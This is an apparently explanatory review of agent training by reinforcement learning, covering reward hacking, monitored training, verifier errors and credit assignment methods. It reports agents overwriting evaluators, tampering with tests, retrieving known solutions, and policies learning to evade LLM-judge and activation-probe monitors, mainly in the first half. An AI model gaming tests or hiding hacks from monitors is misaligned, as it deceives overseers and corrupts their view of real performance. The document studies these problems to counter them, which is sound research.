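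Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to hack. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, eventually hacked about 60% of problems. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, before starting reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those solutions were hacks, which remained in the data because the researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed the test. Two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then hacked 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, and their true performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples, almost never hacked.

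Fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to make a hack common in some models but not in others. When the researchers cut the set to 2,000 examples and raised the share of hacks to 5%, three smaller models also learned to hack. Agent training often starts from data selected this way, including the SWE-agent-LM-32B trajectories in which Rajan found wrong fixes. Gupta and Joshi report that selecting examples with the true check instead of the editable test removed the inherited hacking.

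They also describe work by Wu and Tang in which a policy's early attempts to overwrite its evaluator failed. The policy went back to solving problems legitimately for a while, then tried again and succeeded, most readily when legitimate solutions earned little reward. One model, Phi-4-mini, ended with a hack rate of 99.9% and solved 1.2% of its problems. A fall in the hack rate halfway through a run is therefore weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

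Current agents already try to exploit their environment or verifier without further training. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 combinations of agent and model on very long coding tasks, and a judge model found such attempts in 13.8% of 1,300 runs. This figure includes runs in which the agent only began to probe the verifier. It also covers many different exploits, so each one is less frequent.

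### Does hacking carry over to other behaviour?

A model that learns to cheat on one coding task can also cheat on others outside its training. In experiments by Khalifa and colleagues, models trained with reinforcement learning on the number game also cheated on two ordinary programming benchmarks, HumanEval and a set of LeetCode problems. The models could see a few of the tests for each problem, and a monitor model checked for solutions that copied values from those tests or returned fixed answers.

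The evidence for wider effects comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025). Khalifa and colleagues cite their work as documenting manipulated tests in production training environments. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, cite it for the finding that models that learn to hack can become generally misaligned, not just on the tasks where they cheated. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* suggests that this result depends on whether the model's behaviour amounts to cheating. If so, a model rewarded for an honest mistake that a weak test misses might not become generally misaligned, though the study didn't test this.

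### The Qwen Team's monitored training

*The Verification Horizon* reports an experiment on agents that repair real repositories, the kind of training study that Gupta and Joshi found missing from the literature. The Qwen Team first closed some shortcuts by removing later commits from each repository's history and cutting network access for tasks that didn't need it. The team then reviewed the trajectories of its Qwen-Turbo model for seven suspicious behaviours. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts.

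| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate when present |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation machinery | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

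Five of the behaviours were associated with below-average pass rates. The team's defences may have worked, but agents may also turn to these behaviours mainly on tasks they are failing, which would lower the pass rate even if the behaviours helped. Retrieving the solution was associated with a pass rate 12 points above average, so although it was rare, it seems to be the behaviour that the reward is most likely to reinforce.

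The team trained the model with and without a monitor. The monitor checks each attempt's commands, network requests, file accesses and edits against a list of patterns, and penalises the tokens of attempts that match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of new attempts, focusing on those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds any new shortcut that recurs to the list.

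In the results, a pass is *clean* if the attempt didn't trigger the monitor and *hacked* if it did. Without the monitor, the reward stayed high or kept rising while clean passes fell sharply late in training. The table gives the final averages over three benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro).

| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pass | 40.22% | 60.53% |
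| Hacked pass | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |
| Monitor triggered, pass or fail | 37.76% | 1.31% |

The monitored model passed fewer tests overall, and nearly all of its passes were clean. But the same monitor was used to train the model and to classify its passes as clean. If the model had learned a shortcut missing from the list, passes that used it would be included in the 60.53%. The fall in total passes is some evidence that the model didn't just hide all its hacks, because if it had, it should have kept most of the passes they earned. It could still have hidden some of them.

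The 40.22% also poorly measures what the unmonitored model could do, because it counts every flagged pass as a failure, even on tasks the model could have solved without a shortcut. Among attempts that didn't trigger the monitor, the unmonitored model passed about 65% and the monitored one about 61%. The whole gain in clean passes therefore came from fewer flagged attempts, not from a higher pass rate among the rest. The two groups of attempts may differ in difficulty, since a model may use shortcuts mostly on hard tasks. Because flagged passes count as failures, the late fall in clean passes could also mean that the model stopped using a skill it still had. Running both models in sandboxes where the shortcuts don't work would show how much skill each had and reveal any hidden dependence on the shortcuts.

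### Does a penalty teach the agent to hide?

An agent that loses reward only when a monitor detects a hack can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by evading detection. Wong and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor read the model's written reasoning. Penalising the hacks that the monitor found could lead the model to keep hacking and disguise its reasoning.

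Their own experiments show that this can happen without any written reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems in an environment where it could overwrite the tests, with ten runs per setting. One monitor was a large language model judge, and the other was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. They set both to flag about 5% of honest attempts and penalised the policy whenever a monitor flagged an attempt. In most runs, the policy still learned to hack. They measured final performance with the loophole closed so that hidden hacking could not inflate it. Performance was only slightly above the untrained model's with the judge, and slightly below it with the probe.

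The judge was vulnerable to explanations and justifications around the code. One type of added explanation appeared in 5% of hacks without monitoring and 29% with the judge. The judge was slightly less accurate on hacks that contained this type of explanation, but the correlation was very weak (−0.03), so these explanations can account for only a small part of the evasion. With the probe, the policy first used hacks that the probe already missed. The policy's internal activations shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores only after hacking had become common.

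The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors leave no pattern for the policy to learn. With the 90% monitor, a hack earned less reward on average than an honest attempt (about 0.8 versus about 1.25). As with verifiers, a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor predictor of how well it will hold up once a policy trains against it.

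This suggests ways to penalise hacking with less risk of teaching concealment. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, although letting a judge reason first helped one model and hurt another. Including easier problems reduced hacking, presumably because honest work then earned more reward. A probe trained on hacks from three earlier runs also suppressed hacking in new runs, but the policy's activations still shifted to evade it, except in exact repeats of those three runs. Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more hacking but made evasion more likely. In some settings in two other environments, medical advice and biographies, monitors designed using these lessons reduced hacking to its level before training.

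The Qwen Team's monitor reads the agent's actions, which gives it an advantage over a judge that sees only finished code. Even if an agent adds a reassuring explanation to its code, the log still shows any request it made to download a solution. Updating the list also helps against shortcuts that the reviewing agent can recognise, but it may do little against one that resembles normal debugging.

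### Hardening the judge and using a trusted grader

If a judge accepts certain empty or formulaic outputs, a team can train it to reject them. Gupta and Joshi report that when Li and colleagues did this, the average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judges recurred. But a new search found outputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The policy in these runs hadn't found them, but a longer run or a stronger policy might. The evidence also comes from a single pairing of policy and judge.

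Periodically grading with a trusted verifier doesn't require anyone to know the flaw in advance. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between their faulty verifier and a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier once every ten steps turned most plateaus into delays. It only slowed the collapse caused by "python", but using the perfect verifier every second step prevented that collapse.

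In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger even when training succeeded. It learned to combine the trigger with correct work, so the faulty verifier accepted every attempt and all further learning came from the steps with trusted grades. If a team went back to using only the faulty verifier after such a run, the training reward would be perfect regardless of the model's true performance.

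For agents, whether trusted grading is practical depends on what can serve as the grader. With 32 attempts per step, as in Amazon's system, grading every tenth step takes an average of about three trusted verdicts per step, and grading every second step takes 16. That may be practical if the trusted grader is a larger test suite, but not if engineers have to read the patches. If the grader is a stronger model, the agent can learn to trigger its errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which policies trained against reasoning judges produced outputs that also fooled the stronger judge meant to supply the true score.

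## What can a model learn from one reward at the end of a long trajectory?

One reward can teach a model which of its actions help, but only through comparison across many attempts, because within a single attempt it treats every action alike. If aₜ is the agent's action at step t and hₜ is everything it has seen before that step, GRPO's update from one attempt of T steps, ignoring clipping and token averaging, is

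update = A · [∇ log π(a₁ | h₁) + ∇ log π(a₂ | h₂) + … + ∇ log π(a_T | h_T)]

Every action in an attempt gets the same advantage A, so the update pushes their probabilities in the same direction. If two attempts in a group of eight succeed in fixing a software bug, each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, as before. The table shows one success and one failure.

| Step | Successful attempt (+1.73 on every step) | Failed attempt (−0.58 on every step) |
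|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the failing test | Runs the failing test |
| 2 | Reads an unrelated file | Finds the faulty function |
| 3 | Finds the faulty function | Fixes it correctly |
| 4 | Fixes it correctly | Runs the test, which passes |
| 5 | Runs the test, which passes | Rewrites another function and breaks it |
| 6 | Submits | Submits |

The update makes the model more likely to read the unrelated file, even though doing so did not help the successful attempt. It also makes the correct diagnosis and correct fix in the failed attempt less likely, by the same amount as the rewrite that caused the failure.

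### When averaging corrects these mistakes

Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts at this task, treated as one large group, and 250 succeed. It reads the unrelated file in 400 of the 1,000 attempts. Reading it has no effect on success, so 100 of those 400 succeed. The 300 failures cancel the undeserved credit that reading the file gets from the 100 successes, since the advantages add up to 100 × 1.732 − 300 × 0.577, which is zero apart from rounding.

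Now suppose that 500 of 1,000 attempts find the faulty function, and that 40% of these succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. The advantages of the attempts that find it sum to 200 × 1.732 − 300 × 0.577, or about +173, and those of the others sum to about −173. The average update therefore favours finding the function, although nobody labelled that step as good.

Averaging works less well when few attempts reach comparable situations. All attempts at a task start from the same point but soon diverge, so by step 60 an attempt may be in a state that no other attempt has reached. The model must then generalise from similar states. Chance can also reinforce a useless habit. If a few lucky successes make the agent read the unrelated file more often, later training won't tend to reverse this, because reading the file doesn't affect the reward.

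The average also measures an action's value under the current policy, so a correct diagnosis gets no reward if the policy can never write the fix that should follow. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that if the chance of success after a decision is P, the number of attempts needed to judge that decision grows as 1/P. A diagnosis that leads to success 2% of the time therefore takes about 25 times as many attempts to judge as one that leads to success half the time.

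More attempts don't correct systematic verifier errors. If the tests always accept a particular bad fix, averaging rewards over more attempts only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong reward.

### Why length alone doesn't set the variance

The number of attempts to average over depends on the variance of the update, which is how much the update differs by chance from one batch of attempts to the next. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, gives two incompatible accounts of how this variance depends on trajectory length. Early on, Zhang says that the variance grows in proportion to the number of turns, and that 100 turns make the signal-to-noise ratio per action roughly 100 times worse. Later, Zhang says that the variance depends on the baseline, the distribution of trajectories and how the actions' gradients vary together, and that there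 is no universal multiplier based on length.

The later account is the better one, because the proportional formula needs extra assumptions. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) lists them. The reward must be only weakly correlated with the gradient of any single action, the gradients at different turns must be roughly uncorrelated, and they must all have about the same covariance, Σ. Then

variance of the update ≈ E[(R − b)²] · T · Σ

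Even under these assumptions, 100 times as many turns would increase the noise only tenfold if we measure it by the standard deviation.

The assumption of equal covariance is doubtful for agents, because many of their commands are routine. When a policy is almost certain to choose an action, that action's gradient is close to zero. For a choice between two options that depends only on its own log-odds, the gradient's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one option. The variances of ten evenly balanced choices add up to 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. For a 100-turn attempt with five evenly balanced choices and 95 routine ones, each 99% certain, the total is 5 × 0.25 + 95 × 0.0099 = 2.19. If rewards vary equally in both cases, the gradient has slightly less variance in the 100-turn attempt, even though it is ten times longer.

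Li's analysis also points to the decisions rather than the number of steps. In an environment that always responds the same way to the same action, all variation in the reward comes from the policy's choices, and Li finds that it arises at a few "critical forks". In the example above, whether the policy finds the faulty function is a modest fork. It moves the chance of success 15 percentage points up or down from its average of 25%, which gives a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225, or 12% of the reward's total variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Changing web pages and flaky tests add variation that the policy's choices don't explain.

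The variance at a given step also depends on the size of the gradient. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) expresses this variance as the product of the gradient's size and the variance of the reward signal after subtracting the baseline. Rare actions have large gradients, so a misleading reward for an unusual command can disturb the model more than the same reward for a routine one. Better credit assignment can remove only part of the noise, because some of the variance is inherent to the task. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) separates this part from the variance caused by imperfect credit assignment.

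### When almost every attempt fails

In the earlier example of a task that the policy solves 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, so the reward gives no update. Pu and colleagues give the general formula for the share of groups that contain both successes and failures:

share of informative groups = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate and n the group size. At a 2% success rate, making 80% of groups informative takes about 80 attempts per group.

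An imperfect verifier makes more groups look informative. With the error rates from that example (5% false positives and 10% false negatives), the share of groups of eight that produce no update falls to 57%. All the added updates come from groups in which every attempt was wrong but the verifier rewarded at least one. The table shows the results for larger groups.

| Attempts per group | Groups with an update, perfect verifier | Groups with an update, imperfect verifier | Share of the imperfect verifier's updates with no correct attempt rewarded |
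|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 43% | 68% |
| 32 | 48% | 89% | 51% |
| 128 | 92% | almost 100% | 10% |

An update from a larger group is more likely to include a real success, but still only 27% of rewarded attempts are correct. A team that monitors only the share of groups that produce an update could mistake false positives for better exploration.

### The echo trap

Several studies have seen agent training collapse under outcome rewards. The best-known pattern is the *echo trap*, in which a policy settles into repeating the same reasoning phrases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe it in *RAGEN*, where they trained small Qwen2.5 models with PPO and GRPO in four environments. They used a 0.5-billion-parameter model for Bandit (a single choice with a random payoff), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and Frozen Lake (crossing a slippery grid), and a 3-billion-parameter model for WebShop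 (a simulated shop). Each batch had eight starting prompts, with 16 attempts per prompt and up to five turns per attempt.

In Bandit and Sokoban, performance rose at first, then collapsed with both PPO and GRPO, although PPO lasted longer. In Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable. WebShop training succeeded with both algorithms, which the researchers attribute to the model's good initial performance and its knowledge of language. The spread of rewards within groups often narrowed before the collapse. With PPO in Frozen Lake, the spread fell at step 40, and the average reward collapsed around step 90.

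Zhang's survey cites the echo trap in its discussion of long trajectories, and the early passage attributes it to noise accumulated over many turns. The experiments don't support length as the main cause, since no attempt had more than five turns and one of the environments where training collapsed has only one. Training small models repeatedly on a narrow set of situations seems at least as likely to be the cause.

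Dropping the prompts whose rewards varied least helped. In Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping the 75% of prompts with the most variation extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited less. But with an unreliable verifier, this filter also keeps groups whose only variation comes from false positives. In the 2% example, a group of eight with one false success has the same reward variation as a group of eight with one real success.

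*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) explains why prompts whose attempts all receive the same reward can do harm. Many training setups add a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output. When the researchers sorted prompts by reward variation, the gradient from the reward shrank as the variation fell, but the gradient from these extra terms stayed the same. A prompt on which every attempt fails can therefore still change the model, in a direction unrelated to the task. The researchers link this to *template collapse*, in which the reasoning still varies between attempts but no longer depends on the question.

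A third study, *EvoTrainer* (2026), uses "echo trap" for a different symptom, attempts that run for more than 60 turns and earn no reward for correctness. During training of its coding agent, which was built on a 4-billion-parameter model, the average attempt grew from about 36 turns to 76. A filter for degenerate attempts caught 23 at first and 194 later, though it also counts attempts that give up early or never edit a file. The validation score rose from 29.7% to 33.3% over the same run, so the score alone would not have shown the problem.

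### Outcome rewards that were enough

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that researchers commonly think a single outcome reward becomes uninformative as tasks get longer, so they add signals for individual steps. Pu and colleagues argue that this limit comes largely from how people train models. Their evidence is an agent built on Qwen3-14B that learned AppWorld tasks from outcome rewards alone, after the environment repairs described earlier.

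An attempt earned 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise. Attempts were limited to 50 turns and averaged 42.5, with the model writing about 11,000 tokens per attempt. To get informative groups more often, the researchers ran 32 attempts per task and kept the hardest tasks, which earlier work with smaller groups had dropped as harmful. If the policy solves a task 5% of the time, increasing the group size from eight attempts to 32 raises the share of informative groups from 34% to 81%.

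They also tried to stop the policy from narrowing as it revisited the same 90 tasks. A light KL penalty kept it close to the original model, and each batch of attempts produced only one update, so the model never trained on attempts by an older version of itself. The loss weighted every token equally, so tokens in long attempts counted as much as tokens in short ones.

After 90 training steps, the agent completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks, compared with 22.8% for the original model under the same limits. Groups where every attempt failed disappeared within about ten steps, and the hardest tasks kept producing informative groups long after the easier ones had stopped. The researchers then retrained the agent six times, changing one setting each time.

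| Training | Standard test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full method | 79.5% |
| Reward for the share of tests passed | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each attempt first | 74.1% |
| Hardest tasks removed | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 72.5% |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% |

The original model could already solve some of these tasks, so training did not start from a success rate of zero. But training did more than make those occasional successes reliable. With four attempts per task and more generous limits, the original model solved 58.9% of the tasks at least once, well below the trained agent's average on a single attempt.

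Each setting had only one training run, so the ablations are less precise than they look. Using eight attempts per task also cut the total data to a quarter, so the 16-point loss doesn't isolate the effect of group size. The 1.8-point difference for partial credit is small enough that another run might reverse it. None of the six variants rewarded individual steps, so the experiment shows that outcome rewards can work here but doesn't compare them with step rewards.

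Removing the KL penalty lowered performance by seven points, which seems to conflict with *RAGEN-2*. The strength of the extra terms may explain the difference. Pu and colleagues used a very small penalty and no bonus for varied output, so the penalty may have preserved variety without overwhelming the reward. Neither study tests this explanation.

The method also worked for software repair. Training Qwen3.5-9B with groups of 16 raised its success on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%, and none of the training tasks came from the benchmark's repositories. In both domains, programs grade the result and attempts last tens of turns. Pu and colleagues make no claim about browser tasks or open-ended research. The method takes a lot of compute. The AppWorld run used 259,200 attempts, 2,880 per task, and took 42 hours on 64 GPUs.

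### Waiting for the last attempt

GRPO can't calculate advantages for a group until every attempt in it has been graded. If each attempt has a 10% chance of being unusually slow, 57% of groups of eight will contain at least one slow attempt, as will 97% of groups of 32. Larger groups help when successes are rare, but they also delay training longer.

Asynchronous training reduces the waiting by updating the model from finished groups while other attempts continue. Even so, the learner in Amazon's system was idle for 65% to 78% of its time in three production campaigns because it was waiting for data. Yan and colleagues traced the attempts whose completion ended these waits. Getting a sandbox for the agent accounted for at most 0.9% of the learner's time, and running one test suite for 8% to 11%. The time the model takes to write is probably a larger cause, since sandboxes in a sample of attempts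 were idle for 74% to 91% of their lifetime, waiting for the next action.

Asynchronous training uses stale data. If the learner updates the policy every five minutes, a ten-minute attempt comes from a policy about two versions old by the time it finishes, and an hour-long attempt from one about 12 versions old. The ratio of new to old token probabilities partly corrects for this, but clipping limits how much the learner can learn from tokens whose probabilities have changed a lot. The longest attempts are the most out of date, and they may include the only successes on hard tasks.

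It is unclear how much harm stale data does. In the AppWorld variant with two updates per batch, the second update used attempts from the policy before the first, and the final score fell by 17.4 points. But this variant also made twice as many updates, each from half as many attempts. Clipping affected fewer than 0.3% of tokens, which suggests that the policy had barely changed between the two updates. Pu and colleagues therefore don't attribute the drop to stale data.

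A trainer can avoid both waiting and stale data by dropping late attempts. This favours short attempts more strongly than excluding crashes does, because the cut-off removes every attempt that exceeds it. Suppose a quick method takes 20 minutes and succeeds 30% of the time, while a thorough one takes an hour and succeeds 60% of the time. With a 45-minute cut-off, the trainer receives only attempts that use the quick method, so it never reinforces the more successful one.

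### Raising the time limit in stages

Some tasks take too long to finish within one training iteration. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning papers, which can take more than 12 hours per attempt. They first trained it on examples from a stronger model, then by reinforcement learning with a time limit that rose from two hours to four and then six. Attempts that were unfinished when an iteration ended continued in the next one. This avoids discarding long attempts, but an attempt can then contain actions by several versions of the policy.

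On PaperBench, a benchmark of such reproductions, the agent scored 55.9 after learning from examples. Its score rose to 57.3 after reinforcement learning with the two-hour limit, 58.7 with four hours and 62.6 with six. The ablation didn't include an agent trained with a six-hour limit from the start, so we can't tell whether raising the limit gradually helped or whether longer limits and more training would have done as well in any order. The agent also improved only slightly on shorter tasks. It solved 304 of 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning and 314 after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

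Short time limits were usable here because a judge model graded the code with a rubric, so an agent that had finished a third of the work could earn part of the reward. With a pass-or-fail test, most attempts cut off after two of the 12 hours would score 0, so an early stage of such a curriculum would produce few informative groups.

Pu and colleagues used an approach that needs less compute. They kept the 50-turn limit throughout training and raised it to 100 turns, with almost twice as much text, only for testing. On AppWorld, the trained agent's success rose from 79.5% to 83.2% on the standard tasks and from 54.6% to 66.1% on a harder set that includes unfamiliar applications. The longer AppWorld tests also used less randomness in choosing tokens, so the extra turns may not account for the whole gain. A similar change added 2.3 points on SWE-bench Verified.

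## Do rewards for single steps help, and what errors do they add?

Rewards for single steps are meant to distinguish a correct fix in a failed attempt from a later rewrite that broke it. To do this, the trainer needs information beyond the final verdict. It can use other attempts, the reference answer, the environment's responses, later events in the same attempt, or a trained scorer, but each source adds its own errors. Published comparisons mostly show higher final scores than GRPO but contain little evidence about stability.

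### Comparing attempts that reach the same state

GiGPO extends GRPO by comparing individual steps as well as whole attempts. It finds points where the agent received the same observation in several attempts at a task, then compares the reward each attempt received from that point on.

Suppose three attempts at a household task reach the same kitchen. From there, attempt A finishes on its fifth action, B never finishes, and C finishes on its fifteenth. Success earns a reward of 1, reduced by 5% for each action of delay. The table compares each attempt with the average of the other two.

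| Attempt | Return from the kitchen | Average of the others | Credit for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.81 | 0.24 | +0.57 |
| B | 0 | 0.65 | −0.65 |
| C | 0.49 | 0.41 | +0.08 |

GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward would give A and C the same advantage. Here, C's detour costs it most of the credit.

The comparison is unfair if A was already carrying the object it needed and the others weren't. To reduce this problem, *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (CCPO; Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to attempts whose histories are similar to A's. It measures similarity from a frozen language model's internal representation of recent steps and from simple counts, such as the number of steps taken. If C's history resembles A's much more than B's does, C might get 80% of the weight. The average that A is compared with then rises to 0.39, and A's credit falls to +0.42.

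CCPO also credits a step for the rise in estimated value over the next two steps. This should expose detours within successful attempts, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that it also rewards being closer to the end of a successful attempt. A pointless action shortly before success can therefore earn credit.

Two attempts can look the same to the agent even though their environments differ. For example, a login may have expired in one attempt without this appearing in its text history. Zhang proves that when such differences are hidden, the text, action and result may not be enough to tell even whether the action helped or hurt. A sounder test restores the environment to the moment before the action, tries an alternative, and continues both branches under the same policy. This requires saved sandboxes and many extra runs, so most methods use a proxy that needs fewer resources.

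### Measuring how predictable the answer becomes

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, reward a search agent's tool calls for making the reference answer easier to predict. After each call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far and calculates the average log-probability, ℓ, of the reference answer's tokens. The remaining gap is d = −ℓ + 0.1, and a call that changes it from dₖ to dₖ₊₁ earns

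credit = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

Halving the gap always earns a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. A simple difference would give the same reward for a change from 5.1 to 5.0 as for one from 0.2 to 0.1, although only the second halves the gap. The table gives an invented example.

| Tool call | ℓ afterwards | Gap | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | −3.9 | 4.0 | |
| Search that lists the right page | −3.9 | 4.0 | 0 |
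| Open that page | −0.9 | 1.0 | +1.39 |
| Repeat the search | −0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Open a misleading page | −1.9 | 2.0 | −0.69 |

The credits sum to log(4.0/2.0) = +0.69, which depends only on the first and last gaps. Repeating the search adds nothing.

However, the first search also gets no credit, even though it found the page. TRACE therefore averages each call's credit with that of the next two calls, using weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. The first search now gets (0.8 × 1.39) / 2.44 = +0.45, but a useless call in the same position would get the same credit.

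The trainer multiplies this credit by 0.2 and adds it to the GRPO advantage. This lets the model learn from a group where every attempt fails, but the update then depends entirely on the predictability measure. That measure isn't the agent's chance of success, and a page that mentions the right name in an unrelated context might raise the measure without supporting the answer. Tao and colleagues tested only questions with short answers, and say it is unclear whether the measure would work for long outputs such as a patch across several files.

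### Using the environment's immediate responses

Huo, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Environmental Feedback*, use the messages that the environment returns. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text, "Nothing happens" counts as −1 and a message such as "You open ..." counts as +1. Other messages count as 0. A separate history score is −1 if all the recent messages were negative, and a smaller penalty if none was positive. The method, EFCA, combines the two into a weight:

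weight = 1 + λ(α · feedback + β · history)

It limits the weight to a fixed range, then multiplies the step's return by the result. With the values that scored best in separate tests (λ = 0.4, α = 1.5, β = 0.8), the weight before limiting is 1.6 for a positive message, 0.4 for an isolated failure, and 0.08 for a failure that completes a run of failures.

If an attempt fails and its return is 0, multiplying leaves the return of every step at 0, even a useful one such as a correct diagnosis. In a successful attempt, opening an irrelevant drawer gets the same weight of 1.6 as opening the right one.

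Message rules may also transfer badly to coding. An agent that reproduces a bug before fixing it will see a failing test or an error message, and a rule that treats every error as a bad step would discourage reproducing bugs.

### Letting the value function see the result

PPO's critic normally receives only what the agent has observed so far. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes a critic that receives more during training, which may include the final pass or fail, the test results and later turns. The policy never receives this information, and the finished model runs without the critic. The extra information is meant to make the estimates less noisy, so that training can penalise a local mistake without penalising the whole attempt.

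Giving the critic the final result can also remove the learning signal. In an earlier example, a command found the faulty line and raised the critic's estimate from 0.2 to 0.6, although the attempt later failed. A critic given that result could correctly predict 0 both before and after the command, so the command would get no credit. Without discounting, every step has an advantage of zero if the critic is given the result and predicts it perfectly throughout.

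A second problem is that later events depend on the action being judged, so subtracting an estimate based on those events can change the average direction of the update. A reference patch is safer in this respect because it is fixed before the agent acts. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* doesn't explain how its critic avoids either problem.

The same system penalises malformed and repeated tool calls, and gives failed attempts partial rewards for finding relevant files and passing some tests. It scores file search with F2, a relative of F1 that gives recall more weight:

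F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

If two files matter, an agent that opens both and eight others scores 0.56, the same as an agent that opens one of the two and nothing else.

The reward for passing some tests could give an agent credit for fixing nothing, because pass-to-pass tests already pass on the unrepaired code. If a task had two fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests, and the reward counted them equally, an agent that changed nothing would earn 98% of the full reward. The report says this reward is for measurable progress without regressions, but doesn't give its formula.

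### Training a model to score steps

A *process reward model* is trained to score each step. In mathematics, one way to label its training data is to sample several continuations from a step and call the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. For an agent, each continuation needs an environment restored to its state at that step. Labeling one 50-step trajectory with eight continuations per step would take 400 partial attempts.

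AgentPRM, as Zhang describes it, learns from successive estimates instead. If V(s) is the estimated value of a state, r the reward for the step and s′ the next state, the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. If the model scores one state 0.3 and the next 0.5, with no reward between them, an update with α = 0.1 and γ = 1 (no discounting) raises the first score to 0.32. Over many attempts, these updates carry information from the final result back to earlier steps.

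AgentPRM reportedly needed about an eighth as many samples as the continuation method on tool use, coding and web navigation. This compares two ways of training a step scorer, so it doesn't show how much step scores help compared with training on outcomes alone.

A policy can learn to produce steps that the scorer overrates, just as the agent trained with SWE-World's learned verifier submitted invalid patches that the verifier accepted. If step scores are added up, a policy can also raise its total by adding trivial steps. Suppose a correct solution has three steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 2.7. A wrong solution with one bad step at 0.1 and nine trivial steps at 0.9 totals 8.2.

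PURE, another method in Zhang's survey, values a solution by the score of its worst remaining step instead of the sum of the step scores. The correct solution then gets 0.9 and the padded one 0.1. Padding no longer raises a solution's value, but PURE doesn't help when the scorer misses the bad step and gives it 0.9 too.

### How much do scores improve?

The table compares three of the methods with GRPO. The search figures are averages over four benchmarks, and the GRPO figures for CCPO are derived from the gains CCPO reports. Each cell lists the smaller model's result first.

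| Method and task | Models | GRPO | With step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPO, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5, 1.5B / 7B | 75.3% / 82.0% | 96.9% / 97.4% |
| CCPO, WebShop | Qwen2.5, 1.5B / 7B | 56.5% / 72.9% | 75.0% / 79.4% |
| EFCA, ALFWorld | Qwen2.5, 1.5B / 7B | 77.9% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.0% |
| EFCA, WebShop | Qwen2.5, 1.5B / 7B | 71.4% / 75.0% | 75.9% / 78.9% |
| TRACE, search | Qwen3, 4B / 30B | 29.5% / 32.5% | 34.0% / 38.1% |

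The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* has no comparable result. It doesn't give the model's size or compare its critic with an ordinary critic or with outcome-only training. Its reward curve rises steadily, but the developers had also repaired their sandboxes, so the curve isn't evidence that the critic helped.

The largest gains come from ALFWorld, a small simulated world where attempts often return to the same states and the messages follow fixed patterns. Comparing steps at matching states, as GiGPO does, worked less well for search. When Tao and colleagues trained their search agents with GiGPO, the agents scored about three points lower on average than with GRPO at both model sizes. This may be because two attempts rarely see exactly the same search results, but chance could also explain a gap of this size.

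Most of EFCA's gain also comes from the method it builds on. EFCA adjusts the returns in HGPO, which already compares steps and scores 92.0% on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model. The environment's messages therefore add only 3.3 of the 17 points. With only one of EFCA's two signals, the 1.5B model scored 91.0% or 91.4%, slightly below HGPO alone. The gain at 7B is harder to judge because Huo and colleagues list identical HGPO results for both model sizes.

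GRPO scores 56.5% on WebShop with the 1.5B model in one comparison and 71.4% in the other. That difference is almost as large as CCPO's gain, so we can't use the table to rank the methods. Zhang likewise rejects rankings across papers because their models, budgets and task versions differ.

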